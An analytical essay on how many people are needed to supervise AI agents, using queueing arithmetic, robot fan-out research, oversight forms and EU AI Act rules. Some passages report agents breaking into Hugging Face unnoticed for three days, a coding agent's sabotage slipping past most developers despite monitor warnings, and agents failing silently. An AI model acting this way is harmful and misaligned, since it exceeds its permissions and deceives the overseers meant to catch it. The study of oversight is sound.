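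Little was wrong with the aircraft, and the crew could have held it roughly level until the airspeed readings became valid again, which took about a minute at most. The French investigators, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The stall alarm also misled them. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computer to process as valid, then started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

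Sullenberger's emergency was physically much worse, but its cause was obvious because the pilots had seen the birds and felt the engines fail. They were also already busy with the climb. The Air France crew faced the conditions that Bainbridge described. After hours of cruising on autopilot, they had to diagnose a confusing fault and do the kind of flying they had practised least.

Neither flight shows how often pilots succeed. The BEA also reviewed earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings in much the same way, and those crews kept control. Airlines pay for two pilots at the controls and regular simulator sessions, and few office supervisors have comparable support. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

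## Whether supervisory jobs built on exceptions can last

The number of people a company needs on duty to resolve its agents' exceptions depends on how often the agents escalate, how long each exception takes to resolve, and how many can arrive at once. Better agents escalate less often, which removes most of the work on an ordinary day, but a single event can still cause many of them to escalate at the same time.

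### Staffing for an ordinary hour

Suppose a company runs 100 purchasing agents, each agent raises 0.6 exceptions an hour, and a person takes four minutes to resolve one. The agents would then raise 60 exceptions an hour, which would take 240 minutes to resolve and keep four people busy all the time.

Four people wouldn't be enough, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Staff can't use a quiet ten minutes to answer requests that haven't come yet, so any backlog from a busy period would tend to grow. If the company wants people to be busy no more than 70% of the time, it needs six people (4/0.7 ≈ 5.7, rounded up).

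If better agents raise a tenth as many exceptions, the work falls to 24 minutes an hour, and one supervisor is enough. The table compares the two cases, including what happens if 30 agents need help at the same moment.

| | 0.6 exceptions per agent per hour | 0.06 exceptions per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work per hour | 240 minutes | 24 minutes |
| People on duty | 6 | 1 |
| Share of time they are busy | 67% | 40% |
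| Average wait for an ordinary request | 34 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Time to answer 30 simultaneous requests | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time to clear the backlog if ordinary requests continue | 1 hour | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The ordinary waits come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around the four-minute average. The calculation also assumes that any supervisor can handle any case and that the exceptions left after the improvement are no harder than those before it. If the remaining exceptions took 12 minutes each, the company would need two people on duty instead of one.

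If the agents work day and night, keeping one person on duty takes more than one employee. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per employee each post needs 4.2 people, before holidays and illness. The company would go from about 26 employees to five. Further improvements in the agents would then save very little labour, because the company needs somebody on duty even if no requests come.

### Thirty requests at once

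A common-cause surge of 30 requests, at four minutes each, takes 120 minutes of work in both cases, but the company with better agents has one person to do it. Waymo had the same problem on a larger scale during the San Francisco power cut. If a company sets its staffing by the ordinary workload, the problem gets worse as its agents improve.

The company could keep all six people, but each would then have about four minutes of work in an ordinary hour. During a surge, the 30 agents wait an average of 12 minutes for someone to resolve their requests if six people are on duty, and 62 minutes if only one is. The five extra people therefore save 25 agent-hours per surge. At $10 per agent-hour, as in the earlier example, that is $250, which wouldn't come close to paying for them. Keeping them on duty makes sense only if delay does other harm, as it does when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

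Several companies could share a pool of supervisors, which works well if their surges come at different times but badly if the same failure hits all of them, such as an outage at a carrier they all use. The pool's staff would also know less about each company, so they might take longer on each case.

Answering all 30 requests with one decision would save far more labour. If the same failed booking system caused them all, a supervisor can spend four minutes deciding what to do and send the answer to every agent. A person or a system first has to recognise that the requests share a cause, which is hard when each supervisor sees only a few. If the company gets good at this, it will no longer need many people even to handle the surge.

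### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have studied a similar staffing problem for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on interaction effort, which is roughly how long a person needs to get it going again:

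fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

In the first example above, an agent works alone for 96 minutes and then needs four minutes of help, so fan-out is (96 + 4)/4, or 25. This is the same ratio as 100 agents to four fully occupied people. Like the span formula for experts and workers, it gives an upper limit that doesn't allow for queues.

Olsen and Goodrich explain why the real number is often lower. People have to remember what each robot is doing, so interaction effort rises as they take on more robots. A robot can also seem to be making progress while it heads into a dead end. In their experiments, users often saw such problems before the robot detected them, so the time until the robot stopped was a poor measure of how long users could ignore it. Slowing a robot down can also lengthen its neglect time without making it more useful.

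Later research refined the measure. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that a person's capacity to control several drones probably depends on how much attention each drone's tasks require, as well as on the number of drones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that a new model that accounts for the human element gives more accurate estimates.

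Measured numbers for coding agents are much lower than 25. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once. They most commonly ran three, and their maximum in their usual set-ups ranged from three to eight. One developer also sent small, separate tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. The developers said they most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that most needed an immediate response. Some agents waited for an answer until somebody happened to look.

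The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans how to divide the work, records what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes for each set.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
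| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Better software therefore let each person run more agents, but participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. Participants also didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger project. A supervisor responsible for finding silent defects might manage fewer than three or four agents. But most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and the tasks were short, so the agents often needed new work. Longer tasks would give each agent more neglect time.

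The limit also depends on what the person is supposed to know about each agent. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants the law to ban large swarms. He cites about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem. If each agent raised exceptions at the first rate above, handling them would occupy 400 people full time. Waymo can have about 43 cars per remote assistant because the assistants answer occasional questions without trying to follow what every car is doing.

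### Failures that never join the queue

These calculations count requests for help, so they leave out silent failures. Suppose each of the 100 purchasing agents completes ten orders an hour, and one order in 1,000 goes wrong without anybody noticing. The company averages one silent failure an hour, but its supervisors have no extra work. If an agent that used to ask about doubtful invoices starts paying them instead, the number of requests falls, and the company may think it needs fewer supervisors.

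The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, didn't ask for help either. Bolling writes that the breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised the company's own agents were responsible. Agents can also leave less dramatic failures unreported. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, describes a study that found 6,623 reports of agent failures in Reddit posts and surveyed 73 experienced users. Its central finding was that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's expectations about how to do it.

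The company has to search for silent failures, which can take far more labour than answering agents' requests. Checking all 1,000 orders an hour, at four minutes each, would occupy 67 people, compared with four for the exceptions that agents report. Checking a random 5% would occupy a little over three people, but even perfect reviewers would find only about one silent failure in 20.

A sample is more useful for estimating the failure rate. If reviewers check 3,000 random orders and find no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, assuming reviewers would have caught any error. At four minutes each, those checks take 200 hours. The company would need about the same sample if it had 1,000 agents instead of 100, as long as they did similar work. Companies could therefore still need auditors as they add agents, without having to hire many more.

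### Five forms of supervision

"Supervising agents" can mean several jobs, each of which needs different steps of exception handling from a person.

| Form | What the person contributes | What makes it fail | What would make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Noticing a bad proposal and giving authority | Too many proposals to read | Permissions set in advance, or actions that are easy to undo |
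| Monitoring | Noticing faults and sometimes diagnosing them | Rare faults and wandering attention | Automatic monitors that miss fewer faults |
| Handling escalations | Diagnosis, replanning and authority | Silent failures, surges and lack of practice | Agents that can resolve the cases and have permission to do so |
| Auditing samples | Noticing and diagnosing faults afterwards | Rare faults outside the sample, or damage that nobody can undo | Reliable automatic checks on every case |
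| Setting policy | Replanning in advance and deciding what agents may do | Cases that nobody foresaw | Institutions that accept an AI's decision about which risks to take |

Having a person approve each action may be the first form of oversight to stop working as the number of actions grows, because people stop reading what they approve, even though it looks like the strictest form. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that software never approves automatically, and a second check by a different system. A company that followed this advice would need people for fewer approvals, but each approval would matter more.

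Checks can also become less frequent within a single task. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* derives a rule that, under certain assumptions, the gaps between checks should stay the same or lengthen as the work proceeds. The researchers tested the rule on agents writing literature reviews and building websites. Early checks make sense if an early mistake would spoil everything that follows, but the rule doesn't cover a dangerous step at the end, such as a large payment.

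Handling escalations is the form of supervision closest to the popular idea of exception handling as a human job. It relies on the agent to notice the problem, which agents often fail to do. If agents got much better at noticing problems but not at replanning, people would have more escalations to handle. If agents improved at both, people would mainly handle cases where the agent lacked information or permission.

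One person often does several of these jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers oversee coding agents from configuration and planning until they have verified the result. Park (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied the workflows of 19 experienced developers and then examined discussions among developers on Reddit. Developers coped with the demands of supervision by concentrating on planning, passing some supervision to other agents, and turning advice they often repeated into reusable instructions.

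This moves the job from handling individual exceptions towards setting policy. A purchasing manager who writes down when an agent may switch carriers resolves many exceptions in advance. Policies need revision, and many firms have yet to write good ones. Bolling cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to use agents within two years, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. There may be plenty of this work for some time. But one policy can cover ten agents or 10,000, so the work doesn't need to grow with the number of agents.

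### Supervisors whose advice becomes training data

Gorman cites *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people make long workflows more stable, but the study measured something different. Two people guided an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 through 18 AI research tasks and advised it when it went off course. They might check on it every ten minutes while it wrote a training script and every six hours while the script ran. The researchers then filtered out the bad steps and trained another model, GLM-4.5, on the rest.

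The trained model averaged 21.86 on 20 other research tasks, scored from 0 to 100. A version trained on runs without human guidance averaged 12.66, and the original model averaged 11.85. The abstract gives the gain from human guidance as 28%, but these averages imply 73%. The trained model also kept improving its results for up to 16 hours, while the original model stopped improving after about four.

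The people helped to produce the training data but didn't supervise the model during the test. The study therefore doesn't show that live supervision makes agents reliable, and it doesn't measure how many agents a person can supervise. It gives some evidence that human advice is valuable, at least for models of that period. But it shows how supervisors can make themselves less necessary, since the trained model kept some of the benefit of their advice after they stopped giving it.

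Fu and colleagues expect this kind of guidance to remain useful until groups of agents are better than the best human professionals at finding problems and giving advice. Supervisors whose employers record their decisions may be training agents to take over the repetitive part of the job. The supervisors would still handle cases that are new each time or depend on information they don't write down.

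### AI as the first-line supervisor

Companies can reduce the number of supervisors before agents can resolve all their own exceptions, by having another AI system take the agents' requests first and pass on only those it can't resolve. ParallelPilot does a simple version of this by using a language model to decide which agents seem to need attention, though the developer still answers them.

If a first-line AI resolves 80% of the 60 requests an hour in the original example, people receive the other 12, which are harder and take ten minutes each. That is 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy two people. With the same 70% limit, the company needs three supervisors on duty instead of six, though the harder work may raise their pay.

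The first-line AI can help in a surge too, by recognising that 30 requests have the same cause and answering them together. But if it misjudges the cause, it can give all 30 agents the same wrong answer within seconds. The risk is greater if it uses the same model as the agents, because it may miss the same faults.

Human review may not help even when an AI finds the fault. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts. Blocking the code automatically until somebody had dealt with the warning would have been safer than leaving the decision to a busy developer. This might also block good code, so the company would need to know how often the monitor raised false alarms.

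These arrangements weaken the argument that supervision must stay human because agents make mistakes. The company can compare the errors left after an AI check with those left after a human check, and keep whichever check gives better results for the money.

### Ability and accountability

A company that hires supervisors for their ability needs fewer of them as agents improve. If it hires them to be accountable, as in the institutional reading of the claim, demand can last longer. But that demand may not provide much work, since one manager can be accountable for many agents.

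The European Union's AI Act creates demand for accountable people. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard its output and stop it. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the text as amended in July 2026, Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

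The duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include some uses in hiring, education and essential services. The date is August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some machinery, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

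The Act protects the role of overseer more than the number of jobs. Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their staff for oversight and sets no minimum number of people per system. Ordering pump seals isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so this law would let the factory run its purchasing agent without an overseer. Where the duty does apply, the overseer must have the competence and authority to intervene, so a person who signs whatever the system proposes wouldn't satisfy it. Companies will therefore need overseers who are capable as well as accountable, and will have to deal with the poor attention and fading skill that affect human fallbacks.

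Rules for particular industries can be more specific. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" available, even if they rarely need one. This person can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The law guarantees a human role however well AI performs on benchmarks, though lawmakers could change the rule if driverless vehicles proved safer without a supervisor.

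Companies may also assign accountability to people who have little control. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you’re always in control". The assurance depends on users noticing a problem in time to interrupt, which Passi and Singh argue is neither easy nor natural. If a company mainly wants somebody to blame, it can fill the role cheaply with a person who has little time or training. The job might last, but its survival would not be evidence that people are good at handling exceptions.

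### Evidence on jobs

There seem to be no published figures on how many people mainly supervise AI agents, or on hiring and job losses in that work. It is hard to count partly because much of it is done within existing jobs. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users, who were research interns, software engineers, researchers and engineering managers. An employment survey would count them under those titles, even though they estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several agents at once.

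The share of work devoted to supervision may be growing. According to Neely, Anthropic reported that "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% of its agent sessions in six months. Meta work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. But the figures measure agent sessions rather than employees' hours, so agents may be doing much of the extra supervision themselves. They also come from a single AI company and don't show whether it hired more people to supervise agents or fewer to do the underlying work.

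Waymo's remote assistants are a clearer example of a separate supervisory job. Keeping 70 on duty day and night takes about 300 full-time employees, by the same arithmetic as before. If the fleet grew tenfold and each car needed a tenth as much help, Waymo would need about the same number of assistants for ordinary requests, but it would have ten times as many cars to deal with in a power cut.
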